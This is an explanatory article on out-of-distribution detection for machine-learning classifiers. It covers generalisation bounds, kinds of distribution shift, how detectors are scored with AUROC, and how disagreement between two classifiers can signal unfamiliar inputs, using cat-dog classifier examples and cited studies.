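# Generalisation within the training distribution as a basis for detecting unfamiliar inputs

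## What does it mean for an input to lie outside the training distribution?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, that an input comes from a different source than the model's training examples. It is needed because a model gives an answer for any input it receives. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a program that recognises dishes in photographs. Without a check, the program will name a dish even when the photograph is a selfie.

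Many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs rely on the observation that a trained model usually predicts well on new inputs from the source of its training data. A sign of unreliability (an error, low confidence, or disagreement with a second model) therefore suggests that the input is unfamiliar and that the prediction may be wrong. The model's reliability on familiar inputs keeps false alarms rare there, but it does not guarantee that an unfamiliar input will raise an alarm. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it a cat or a dog.

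### The source and the sample

Suppose the builders of such a classifier download 20,000 photographs from a website for pet owners, label each one "cat" or "dog", and run a procedure that adjusts the classifier until its outputs match most of the labels. The training distribution is a probability distribution that describes the source of those photographs. It gives the probability $P(x, y)$ that the source produces an image $x$ with a label $y$. In this distribution, tabbies on sofas are common, hairless cats are rare, and X-rays of dogs are practically absent. Nobody can write down such a distribution for photographs, and the builders know it only through their sample.

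Theorists usually also assume that the examples are independent draws from the same $P$, so knowing one photograph does not help to predict which others turn up. Twenty frames from a single video of a cat violate this assumption. If ten end up in the training set and ten in the test set, the test partly measures whether the classifier can recognise that one cat.

Training error is the share of the training examples that the finished model gets wrong. Held-out error is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same distribution that the builders kept out of training. Held-out error is normally higher, sometimes much higher, because a model can fit accidental features of the examples it learned from. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), an image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in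 ten classes, misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images (about 0.25%) and about 6.3% of the test images. In-distribution generalisation means that held-out error is low, but not necessarily zero, and the remaining mistakes on familiar inputs matter below.

### A cartoon cat and an aeroplane

A new photograph of a cat from the pet website is an in-distribution input, even though the classifier never processed that photograph in training. A cartoon cat is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, since the website carries only photographs. The distribution of images has changed, but the correct label for each image has not, because a cartoon cat is still a cat. This is covariate shift, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write as $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$ with $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$. An aeroplane is OOD through semantic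 shift, because its correct label is not one of the two the classifier learned. The classifier may well still label the cartoon correctly, but it cannot do so for the aeroplane.

An input can lie outside the training distribution because it belongs to a new category or because its appearance has changed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these two shifts as separate axes, since one input can combine them, as a cartoon of an aeroplane does when the training set contains only photographs of other objects. When a system encounters its first bicycle, it needs a warning that the category is unknown. At night, the same system may encounter only familiar categories and still perform worse.

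These definitions can be hard to apply. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky consider a classifier that learned to tell dogs from vehicles and then receives a cat. The cat's label is new, but the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an unusual animal. They consider it unclear whether to call the cat OOD. Missing documentation can also cause difficulty. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of scanned documents, found that studies had used receipts and business cards as OOD test material although the collection's "budget" category contains receipts and its "resume" category contains business cards. The researchers could not have known this, because the collection's creators had published no definitions of the categories.

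Covariate shift also comes in degrees. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images step by step, and the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Strictly, the images left the training distribution at the first step, because any deliberate brightening creates a new source, but few people would want an alarm for a change that doesn't reduce the model's accuracy.

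OOD can be defined by an input's origin alone, regardless of how closely the input resembles the training data. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) assumes that new images come from a mixture of the training distribution, $P$, and another distribution, $Q$. A hidden variable, $Z$, records which distribution produced each image, and the detector must infer $Z$ from the image. Under this definition, a photo of a tabby from a vet's archive can be OOD even if it looks like any tabby on the pet website. If $P$ and $Q$ can both produce the same image, no detector that uses only the image can always be right.

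Whether an input outside the training distribution should raise an alarm depends on the use. Yang and colleagues observe in their 2021 survey that people usually expect an image classifier to cope with covariate shift and to refuse only when the category is new. They may want a medical classifier to refuse any input that departs from the training conditions.

### Three questions about one image

Someone who wonders whether to trust a classifier on a particular image may be asking whether the image came from a different source than the training data, whether the classifier's answer is wrong, or whether the training data determine the right answer. Researchers often confuse these questions, understandably, since the same score can be evidence on all three.

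In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) considered two related problems: predicting whether a classifier will err on a held-out example, and predicting whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They tried the same measure for both, the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class.

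A network can correctly label an image from outside the training distribution and mislabel one from inside it. Guérin and colleagues show a cat that the network still labels correctly under the strongest brightening, and an unaltered frog that it gets wrong. They also simulated a detector that perfectly separates OOD from in-distribution images and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. Even in the 18 experiments where every OOD image belonged to a new class, and so was bound to produce an error, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. The errors it missed were on in-distribution images, which such a detector always accepts.

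The terminology is not settled. Guérin and colleagues call the detection of model errors "out-of-model-scope" detection, to distinguish it from OOD detection. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky report that other researchers keep the term OOD but count an image as in-distribution if the model classifies it correctly. Safety engineers also draw a boundary around the intended operating conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and they assign separate monitors to the operating conditions, the training distribution and the model's errors. Light rain, for example, might be among the specified operating conditions but absent from the training images.

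Training data provide enough evidence to settle an image's label if every plausible rule that fits the training examples gives the image that label. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) built a training set that leaves many labels open. From a public collection of cat and dog photographs, they kept only bright dogs and dark cats, 10,047 images in all. The rule "bright animals are dogs" fits this set, and so does a rule based on the animal's shape. The two rules give opposite answers for a dark dog, and the data give no reason to prefer either. Kim and colleagues call learning from such data, without further information, an ill-posed problem.

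Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Network Randomization*, trained a standard network on the same kind of set. It classified 95.0% of the bright dogs and dark cats correctly, but only 40.3% of the dark dogs and bright cats. That is worse than chance, so the network must have relied heavily on brightness. When they randomly altered the look of the training images, accuracy on the dark dogs and bright cats rose to 84.4%. The original photographs gave no more information than before about whether to classify by species or brightness. The researchers favoured species by assuming that colour and texture are irrelevant. Counterexamples in the data can also favour species. *Fair Contrastive Learning for Facial Attribute Classification* (2022) describes the task as almost unsolvable from image-level labels when colour and species always match, and so uses 685 white cats and black dogs alongside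 3,425 images that follow the pattern.

For a classifier trained only on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, with brightness and shape as the plausible rules, the answers to the three questions can combine like this:

| Image, and the label the classifier gives it | From another source? | Label wrong? | Do the training data settle the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photograph of a dark cat, "cat" | No | No | Yes |
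| New photograph of a dark cat, "dog" | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cartoon of a bright dog, "dog" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Photograph of a dark dog, "dog" | Yes | No | No |
| Photograph of an aeroplane, "cat" | Yes | Yes | Neither label is right |

A monitor that looks only for errors will miss a dark dog that the classifier labels correctly by luck. An input can also have an open label without coming from a different source. If the pet website carried one dark dog per 100,000 photographs and the builders' sample happened to contain none, a dark dog would be an in-distribution input and its label would be just as open. Whether a label is open also depends on which rules count as "plausible", because if every conceivable rule counts, no finite sample can settle the label of any new image.

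*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for systems that notice when the training data leave a classification underdetermined and then consult a person. It uses Soares and Fallenstein's (2014) name for this problem, inductive ambiguity identification. Its example is an old parable about a network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Taylor and colleagues wanted a classifier that would recognise that its training set held no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and consult a person. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich had told them of a similar case from his laboratory, where a classifier identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, which differed because the slides for different bugs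 came from different days.

Taylor and colleagues set a demanding standard, a guarantee that the learner makes no significant mistakes after an initial period. This points towards learners that may answer "I don't know". They also held that the underlying technical challenge was the same as in work on robustness to changes of distribution. The two problems overlap largely but not completely. For example, the cartoon of the bright dog comes from a new source, yet the two rules still agree on it.

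### How to score a detector

A detector scores each input, with a higher score taken as a sign of unfamiliarity, and flags every input whose score reaches a threshold. Its false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs it flags, and its detection rate is the share of OOD inputs it flags.

Suppose a detector flags any image that scores at or above a threshold. It gives five new pet photographs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, a cartoon cat 0.35, a cartoon dog 0.6, and two aeroplanes 0.8 and 0.9. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags one of the five photographs and three of the four OOD images, so the false-alarm rate is 20% and the detection rate is 75%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but also misses the cartoon dog, so the rates fall to 0% and 50%. Lowering it to 0.35 instead catches all four OOD images but adds a second false alarm, so the rates rise to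 40% and 100%.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one OOD input and one in-distribution input. The cartoon cat scores higher than three photographs, the cartoon dog higher than four, and each aeroplane higher than all five, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs from its internal features, and got an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance.

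The same nine scores do worse as predictions of error. Suppose the classifier labels both cartoons correctly, mislabels the photograph that scored 0.2, and inevitably mislabels both aeroplanes. Pairing each of the three errors with each of the six correct answers gives 18 pairs. The mislabelled photograph scores higher than one of the correctly labelled images, and each aeroplane scores higher than all six, so the AUROC is 13/18, about 0.72. A published AUROC therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers used the scores to predict.

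Papers also differ in which class is "positive". In many papers, in-distribution inputs are the positive class, so the "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate" is the share of OOD inputs that a detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of in-distribution inputs. The AUROC is the same under either convention.

It also does not account for how rare OOD inputs are, and Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that it is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in frequency. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. With its threshold at 0.5, the detector above flags 75 of them and 1,980 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so fewer than 4% of its alarms are correct.

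## Why do trained models predict well on inputs like their training data?

The best reason to expect a model to make few mistakes on familiar inputs is that its builders can count its mistakes on held-out examples. Suppose the builders of the cat-dog classifier hold out 10,000 photographs from the pet website and find 78 mistakes, a held-out error of 0.78%. They want to know the true error rate, $R$, which is the probability of a mistake on a new photograph from the same source. Their sample may have been lucky, so $R$ could be higher than 0.78%, but a short calculation puts a limit on how much higher.

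### From a count of mistakes to a limit on the error rate

Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the classifier errs on held-out photograph $i$ and 0 if it does not. The held-out error $\hat R$ is the average of these $n$ values. How likely is it that $\hat R$ falls short of $R$ by some margin $t$ or more? Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches a value $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. Applied to $e^{\lambda n(R-\hat R)}$, for any $\lambda > 0$, and combined with the independence of the photographs, it gives

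$$P(R-\hat R \ge t)\;\le\; e^{-\lambda n t}\prod_{i=1}^{n} E\!\left[e^{\lambda (R-Z_i)}\right].$$

Each $R-Z_i$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved that the expectation is then at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$, so the right-hand side is at most $e^{-\lambda n t+n\lambda^2/8}$. This is smallest at $\lambda=4t$, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}$ equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives Hoeffding's one-sided bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

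$$R \;\le\; \hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 95% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0. With 10,000 photographs, the margin is $\sqrt{3.0/20{,}000}$, or 1.22%, so the true error is at most 0.78% + 1.22% = 2.0%. A detector can use this as the upper bound on expected error for familiar inputs.

The 95% means that if many teams each drew their own held-out sample and computed the limit, it would lie above the true error rate for at least 95% of them. The margin is wider than necessary here because Hoeffding's inequality must also hold for error rates near 50%, where the number of errors varies most between samples. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a limit of about 0.94%. Hoeffding's margin shrinks as the sample grows, from 12.2% with 100 held-out photographs to 0.12% with a million.

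The derivation does not depend on how the classifier works internally, so the builders can use it without a theory of neural networks. They do need independent samples from the distribution on which they will use the classifier, and they must not have used those samples to build it. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) explain in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?* that, without the assumption of a common distribution, a low error on one distribution does not estimate the error on another, and the outputs on out-of-distribution inputs can be arbitrarily bad.

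Builders often bend the rule about not using the held-out examples, since they compare several models on the same set and keep the best. If they fix a list of $k$ candidates in advance, the chance that at least one candidate looks misleadingly good is at most $k$ times the chance for a single one. Replacing $\delta$ by $\delta/k$ pays for this, and the bound then holds for all the candidates at once:

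$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln k+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Choosing among 1,000 classifiers raises the margin from 1.22% to only 2.23%, because $k$ enters through its logarithm.

### The same network can memorise noise

A low held-out error shows that a model generalises but does not explain why. One attempt to explain this is to apply the bound for $k$ candidates to the training set itself. Training picks one function from those the network can compute under some setting of its parameters. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so there are finitely many such functions, and their number can take the place of $k$.

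For a modern network the bound is vacuous, the theorists' term for a bound that excludes no possible error rate. For example, if a network has 1,649,402 parameters, each stored in 32 bits, the class may contain up to $2^{52{,}780{,}864}$ functions. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the margin is then about 1,900%, while an error rate can't exceed 100%. The training set would need more than 18 million images before the bound excluded anything.

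The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity are subtler measures of a class than the number of its members. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, and the Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit random labels. According to *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025), these measures also often give vacuous bounds for large models.

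Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the difficulty famous in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained a network of exactly the size above on CIFAR-10, and it classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. Then they replaced every training label with a random one and trained again with the same architecture and training settings. The network fitted 100% of the random labels, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

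The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same class of functions, so no measure of the class alone can explain why one run generalised and the other did not. The Rademacher complexity is near its maximum for any class that can fit random labels, whatever labels the network receives. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the usual precautions against overfitting, such as penalising large parameters and randomly cropping the images, explain the generalisation. Using both raised test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, but the network generalised without them. The design of the network mattered much more. A plain network with one hidden layer and 1.2 million parameters also fitted the true training labels perfectly, yet classified only about half of the test images correctly.

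Training error is therefore a poor guide to reliability, even on familiar inputs.

### Simple functions and short descriptions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory already covers these results. His main idea is the soft inductive bias, by which a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still favour simple functions among those that fit. His running example is a polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ of very high order, fitted with a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $\gamma>1$. The penalty weighs more heavily on the coefficients of higher powers of $x$. If the data points fall on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them all, but the straight line has the smallest penalty. If the points are pure noise, the polynomial can also fit them. A well-understood model thus reproduces what Zhang and colleagues found in networks.

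The bound for $k$ candidates can take account of such a preference. Before they look at the training data, the analysts give each function $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with weights that sum to at most 1. They then allow $h$ a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$ instead of an equal share. The failure probabilities still sum to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every function satisfies

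$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

Giving every function equal weight recovers the earlier formula. A more useful choice is to give a weight of $2^{-b}$ to a function that takes $b$ bits to describe. The penalty then depends on how far one can compress the trained model, not on how many other functions the network could have learned. With 50,000 training examples, a 1,000-bit description gives a margin of 8.3%, however many parameters the original network has. The weights need not be correct, since a poor choice only loosens the bound.

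This version of the bound gives different results for the two runs of the random-label experiment. A model that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must store about 3.3 bits per label, or about 166,000 bits in total. The margin is then 107%, so the bound places no limit on the error, and the network in fact learned nothing that carried over to new inputs. True labels follow patterns that a model can exploit, so a shorter description can be enough. Wilson cites a 2022 compression bound that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence.

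Related results, called PAC-Bayes bounds, limit the average error of a distribution over functions. They include a penalty for how far this distribution diverges from the weights assigned to the functions in advance, which can be smaller than the penalty for choosing one function. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the bounds depend only on the model's prior weight and its performance on the training data, not on how the builders found the model. The paper also extends the approach to language models that receive further training by reinforcement learning. Analysts then need to compress only the change from the earlier model, because that model already exists before the new data come in.

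For large language models, the hard part is finding a short description of the model. Storing every parameter at lower precision helps, but the description still grows with the number of parameters. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead. A student model generates candidate samples for its own training, and a teacher model, which trains on real data, picks one. Anyone with the same random seed can regenerate the candidates, so the description only has to record which one the teacher picked. This takes few bits when the two models' predictions are similar. Repeating the training with the recorded choices rebuilds the student exactly.

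Measured this way, larger models were simpler. They needed fewer bits than smaller models to reach a given loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces), despite having up to a hundred times as many parameters. When Qiu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion to the model's size, the resulting bound tightened as the models grew. But when they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), the bound was tightest after about one pass through the data. With further passes, the training loss kept falling, but the description grew faster.

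The bound applies to the student, not the teacher, and computing it requires running the whole teacher-student training. The description also includes things the student learned early and later forgot, so it probably overstates the model's complexity. Wilson co-wrote this paper and several earlier ones with similar bounds, so much of the evidence comes from one group of researchers, though anyone can check the mathematics.

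Compression bounds show that a trained network is simple enough to generalise. It is less clear why training finds such a network. Zhang and colleagues pointed to the training algorithm, which for linear models always converges to a solution with small parameters. Wilson thinks the algorithm is not essential. He cites experiments in which researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fit the training data, and got networks that generalised about as well as conventionally trained ones. In his account, the vast majority of settings that fit the data also generalise, and adding parameters increases their share. He still calls it an open question why larger models are more biased towards simple functions.

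A preference for simple functions also helps only if the correct labelling is itself simple. Averaged over all conceivable labellings of the images, no learning method does better than any other. Wilson argues that real data come overwhelmingly from sources with short descriptions, and that the functions networks tend to learn have short descriptions too. The claim about data is plausible for photographs of pets, but it is an empirical observation, not a theorem. A held-out test remains the better way to find out how reliable a particular classifier is, because with 10,000 fresh examples the upper bound on the true error is only 1.2 percentage points above the measured error.

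### What a low average error leaves open

The 2.0% limit is an average over all the photographs the pet website supplies. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 held-out photographs show hairless cats and the classifier mislabels 40 of them. Its error is 80% on hairless cats and 0.38% on the other 9,950 photographs, and the total is still 78 mistakes. A group that makes up a share $p$ of the inputs can have an error rate as high as $R/p$, so a classifier with a true error of 2% could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 2% of the inputs. Checking the group separately takes a lot of data. Even if the classifier labelled all 50 hairless cats correctly, Hoeffding's bound would still allow an error rate of 17.3% on such cats.

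A group missing from the data doesn't even contribute to the average. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale*, an article on the export of AI systems to the Global South, argues that developers often validate systems under much narrower conditions than those in which people later use them.

The bound also assumes that nobody chooses inputs to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. An attacker can search for a slight alteration to a correctly labelled image of a cat that makes the classifier label it a dog. These altered images, called adversarial examples, almost never occur in a random sample, so they hardly affect the held-out error even when they are easy to construct. Shafaei and colleagues note that one alteration can often fool networks with different designs and training data. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites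 a study of skin-lesion classification and brain-scan analysis in which a model's initial accuracy did not predict how well it withstood adversarial examples.

The held-out error can underestimate the average error on new inputs if test examples have leaked into the training set. Suppose a classifier errs on 4% of new photographs, but half of its test photographs are copies of training photographs, which it has memorised. Its test error will be 2%. Near-copies have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Generalizability of Molecular AI Models*, Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2024) varied the overlap between training and test data for models that work on biological molecules. As the overlap shrank, the performance of deep-learning models consistently fell, by amounts that depended on the task and the model. The common precaution of separating molecules by sequence similarity was not enough to assess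 generalisation fully.

### Familiar inputs do not lie between the training examples

We can picture the training images as points in space and a familiar input as a point among them. The convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, makes this picture exact. An image inside the hull is a pixel-by-pixel blend of training images. By a common definition, a model interpolates when its input is inside the hull and extrapolates when its input is outside.

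Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that almost no new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data once the data have more than about 100 dimensions. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. At $d=100$ this threshold is about 11 trillion points. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel.

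*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that this happens because high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near their boundary. In a ball with 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume. Almost every point is therefore close to the surface, and a weighted average of other points rarely lies that far from the centre.

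Natural images don't fill their space evenly and may lie on a surface of much lower dimension. Balestriero and colleagues tested whether this kind of structure reduces the number of points needed, using points from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the curve. They also tested the internal features that a trained network computes from an image. With 10 of the 512 features, about 92% of CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but the share dropped to about 21% with 20 features and practically zero with 30. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) likewise reports that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull of the training set.

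Networks still classify most of those test images correctly. A detector that flagged every image outside the hull would flag almost every familiar image, so "like the training data" has to mean "from the same source" rather than "between the training examples".

### How far accuracy falls in new settings

Collecting new data that matches the training distribution is harder than it sounds. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. They used the same image collections and labelling instructions, and two of the researchers took the role of the students who had labelled CIFAR-10. Models were still less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 for ImageNet.

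The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the original test images to 95.5% on the new ones, so its error rose from 1.6% to 4.5%. Hoeffding's bound, applied to the 10,000 original images, would have given an upper limit of 2.8% on the error. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% confidence interval for the new error starts at 3.6%. Either researchers had tuned their models to the original test images over the years, or the new images came from a slightly different distribution.

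Recht and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by comparing many models. If tuning were the cause, the later models, which had benefited from more of it, should have gained little on the new images. Instead, each percentage point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. They also recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Small differences in how people select images can evidently lower a classifier's accuracy by ten points.

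Larger changes can reduce accuracy far more. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite a 2020 study of a network trained on over 3 million camera-trap photographs of animals from 18 studies across the United States. The network was about 97% accurate within its training domain, but its accuracy dropped to as low as 36% on other collections from the same region. Although 36% is the worst result and not a typical one, it is striking because one would hope that such a large and varied training set would protect against such failures. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue that distance, angle, background and the presence of other species combine in so many ways that no test set covers them all, and that the only true evaluation uses data from the intended deployment. The University of Exeter's *Wildlife imaging shows that AI models aren't as smart as we think*, a news release about their article, also warns that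 people often fail to notice a model's failure until it has done extensive damage.

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. Its AUROC, the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, was 0.942 on the database it was developed on. It scored 0.868 and 0.834 on two databases with similar patients and recording practices, and 0.489, no better than chance, on a database from Amsterdam that differed most in both respects. Four databases are too few to establish a general relation between distance and performance. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, a study of 216,536 intensive-care stays, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) report that models for predicting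 sepsis also often fail on data from hospitals they were not trained on.

Trained models can predict well on inputs like their training data by using shortcuts, such as the bubbles on the microscope slides. In medical images, according to *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, a model may rely on a surgical clip, a text annotation or the noise of a particular scanner. Held-out images from the same hospital contain the same clips and annotations, so the held-out error stays low, but the model performs much worse at a hospital whose images lack them. A preference for simple rules doesn't prevent this, since "look for the clip" may well be the simpler rule.

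Several rules can also fit the held-out data equally well, as brightness and shape did for the bright dogs and dark cats. *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* calls this underspecification, and randomly splitting the data into training and test sets can't reveal it. For medical predictions, *How AI Can Advance Mathematical Biology* therefore recommends tests on patients from other places and on data recorded with other equipment.

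But models can also predict well in some new settings. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues tested models on materials whose chemistry or structural symmetry was missing from the training set. Many of the models did well, including fairly simple ones. When the researchers examined how the models' inputs represented the materials, they found that most of the test materials lay in regions that the training data covered well. A detector that relies on prediction errors would not flag such materials, even though the researchers labelled them out of distribution.

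## How does reliability on familiar inputs become a test for unfamiliar ones?

The cat-dog classifier errs on at most 2% of new photographs from the pet website, so if someone checks an answer by eye and finds a mistake, there is some reason to suspect that the image came from elsewhere. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the classifier errs on unfamiliar images and how common those images are. Suppose it errs on half of them, and they make up 100 of every 10,000 inputs. It then makes 50 mistakes on unfamiliar images and at most 198 on the 9,900 familiar ones, so a mistake raises the probability that an image is unfamiliar from 1% to at least 20%.

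This is an instance of Bayes' rule, which in terms of odds is

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{familiar}\mid\text{error})}=\frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{OOD})}{P(\text{error}\mid\text{familiar})}\times\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{familiar})}.$$

In the example, the classifier errs on 50% of unfamiliar images and 2% of familiar ones, so a mistake is 25 times as likely on an unfamiliar image. Generalisation within the training distribution keeps the error rate on familiar images low but does not affect the rate on unfamiliar ones. If the classifier also erred on only 2% of unfamiliar images, the two rates would be equal, and a mistake would be no evidence of whether an image was familiar.

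While a classifier is in use, people rarely know which of its answers are wrong. To find out, someone would have to label the images by hand, which is the work the classifier is meant to replace. A detector therefore needs a proxy for error that can be measured without labels.

### Two models that disagree cannot both be right

The simplest substitute is a second classifier. Let $f$ and $g$ be two classifiers with error rates of at most $e$ and $e'$ on familiar inputs, and let $y$ be the correct label. If both are right about an image, they give it the same label. Whenever they disagree, at least one is wrong, and so

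$$P(f(x)\neq g(x))\;\le\;P(f(x)\neq y)+P(g(x)\neq y)\;\le\;e+e'.$$

The bound does not require the two classifiers to be independent. If they tend to err on the same images, they disagree less often than the bound allows. Their disagreement rate reaches $e+e'$ only if each has its maximum error rate and they never err on the same image.

Suppose the builders train a second cat-dog classifier and the held-out test again gives an upper limit of 2.0%. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. If both hold, the classifiers disagree on at most 4% of familiar photographs. Now suppose they disagree on 20 of 100 new images. If those images were independent draws from the pet website, there would be at most four disagreements on average, and the probability of 20 or more would be about 3 in a billion.

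That figure depends on both limits holding, but even if both true error rates were 4%, twice the limit, the probability would rise only to about 1 in 9,000. Dependence between the images is a more serious worry. If 20 of the 100 images are frames from one video of an odd-looking cat, all 20 disagreements may come from one chance error.

The same two classifiers reveal much less about a single image. Suppose again that 1% of inputs are OOD, and that the classifiers disagree on 40% of those and on 4% of familiar inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, they will disagree on 40 unfamiliar images and 396 familiar ones. The probability that an image is OOD when they disagree is therefore only 40/436, or about 9%. If they disagreed on only 1% of familiar inputs, the probability would be 29%. To reach 50%, they would have to disagree on no more than about 0.4% of familiar inputs.

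A batch gives stronger evidence than a single input because it repeats the comparison, but only if much of the batch is unfamiliar. If all 100 images in a batch come from a new source, we expect 40 disagreements. If only one does, we expect about 4.4, which is too close to the 4 expected from a familiar batch to notice. Counting disagreements can therefore reveal that a camera has changed, but is unlikely to reveal an occasional unfamiliar image, such as an aeroplane. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) builds a practical test for batches on a related theorem, titled "Disagreement implies covariate shift".

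### Agreement proves little

Agreement between the classifiers is weak evidence that an image is familiar. With the numbers above, they agree on 60 of the 100 unfamiliar images and 9,504 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so agreement lowers the probability that an image is OOD only from 1% to 0.63%. If they disagreed on only 4% of unfamiliar images, as they do on familiar ones, agreement would not lower that probability at all.

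Two classifiers can agree on an unfamiliar image because both are right or because both make the same mistake. For example, a classifier that relies on brightness and one that relies on shape will both correctly label a cartoon of a bright dog "dog". But if both rely on brightness, they will both label a dark dog "cat". This shared error is likely when the two are trained in the same way on the same bright dogs and dark cats. Shafaei and colleagues state that disagreement is a reliable sign of uncertainty only if the models' outputs are not correlated on OOD inputs. Any bias that all the models share, from their design or their training data, weakens the signal.

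They also illustrate how detection depends on which models are compared. They gave random noise to five well-known networks trained on ImageNet and got five different labels: chain-link fence, poncho, chain mail, window screen and cardigan. For another image, two of the networks chose "balance beam", two chose "dust cover" and one chose "pacifier". A detector that compared two networks with the same label would not have flagged this image, while the other eight possible pairs would have disagreed.

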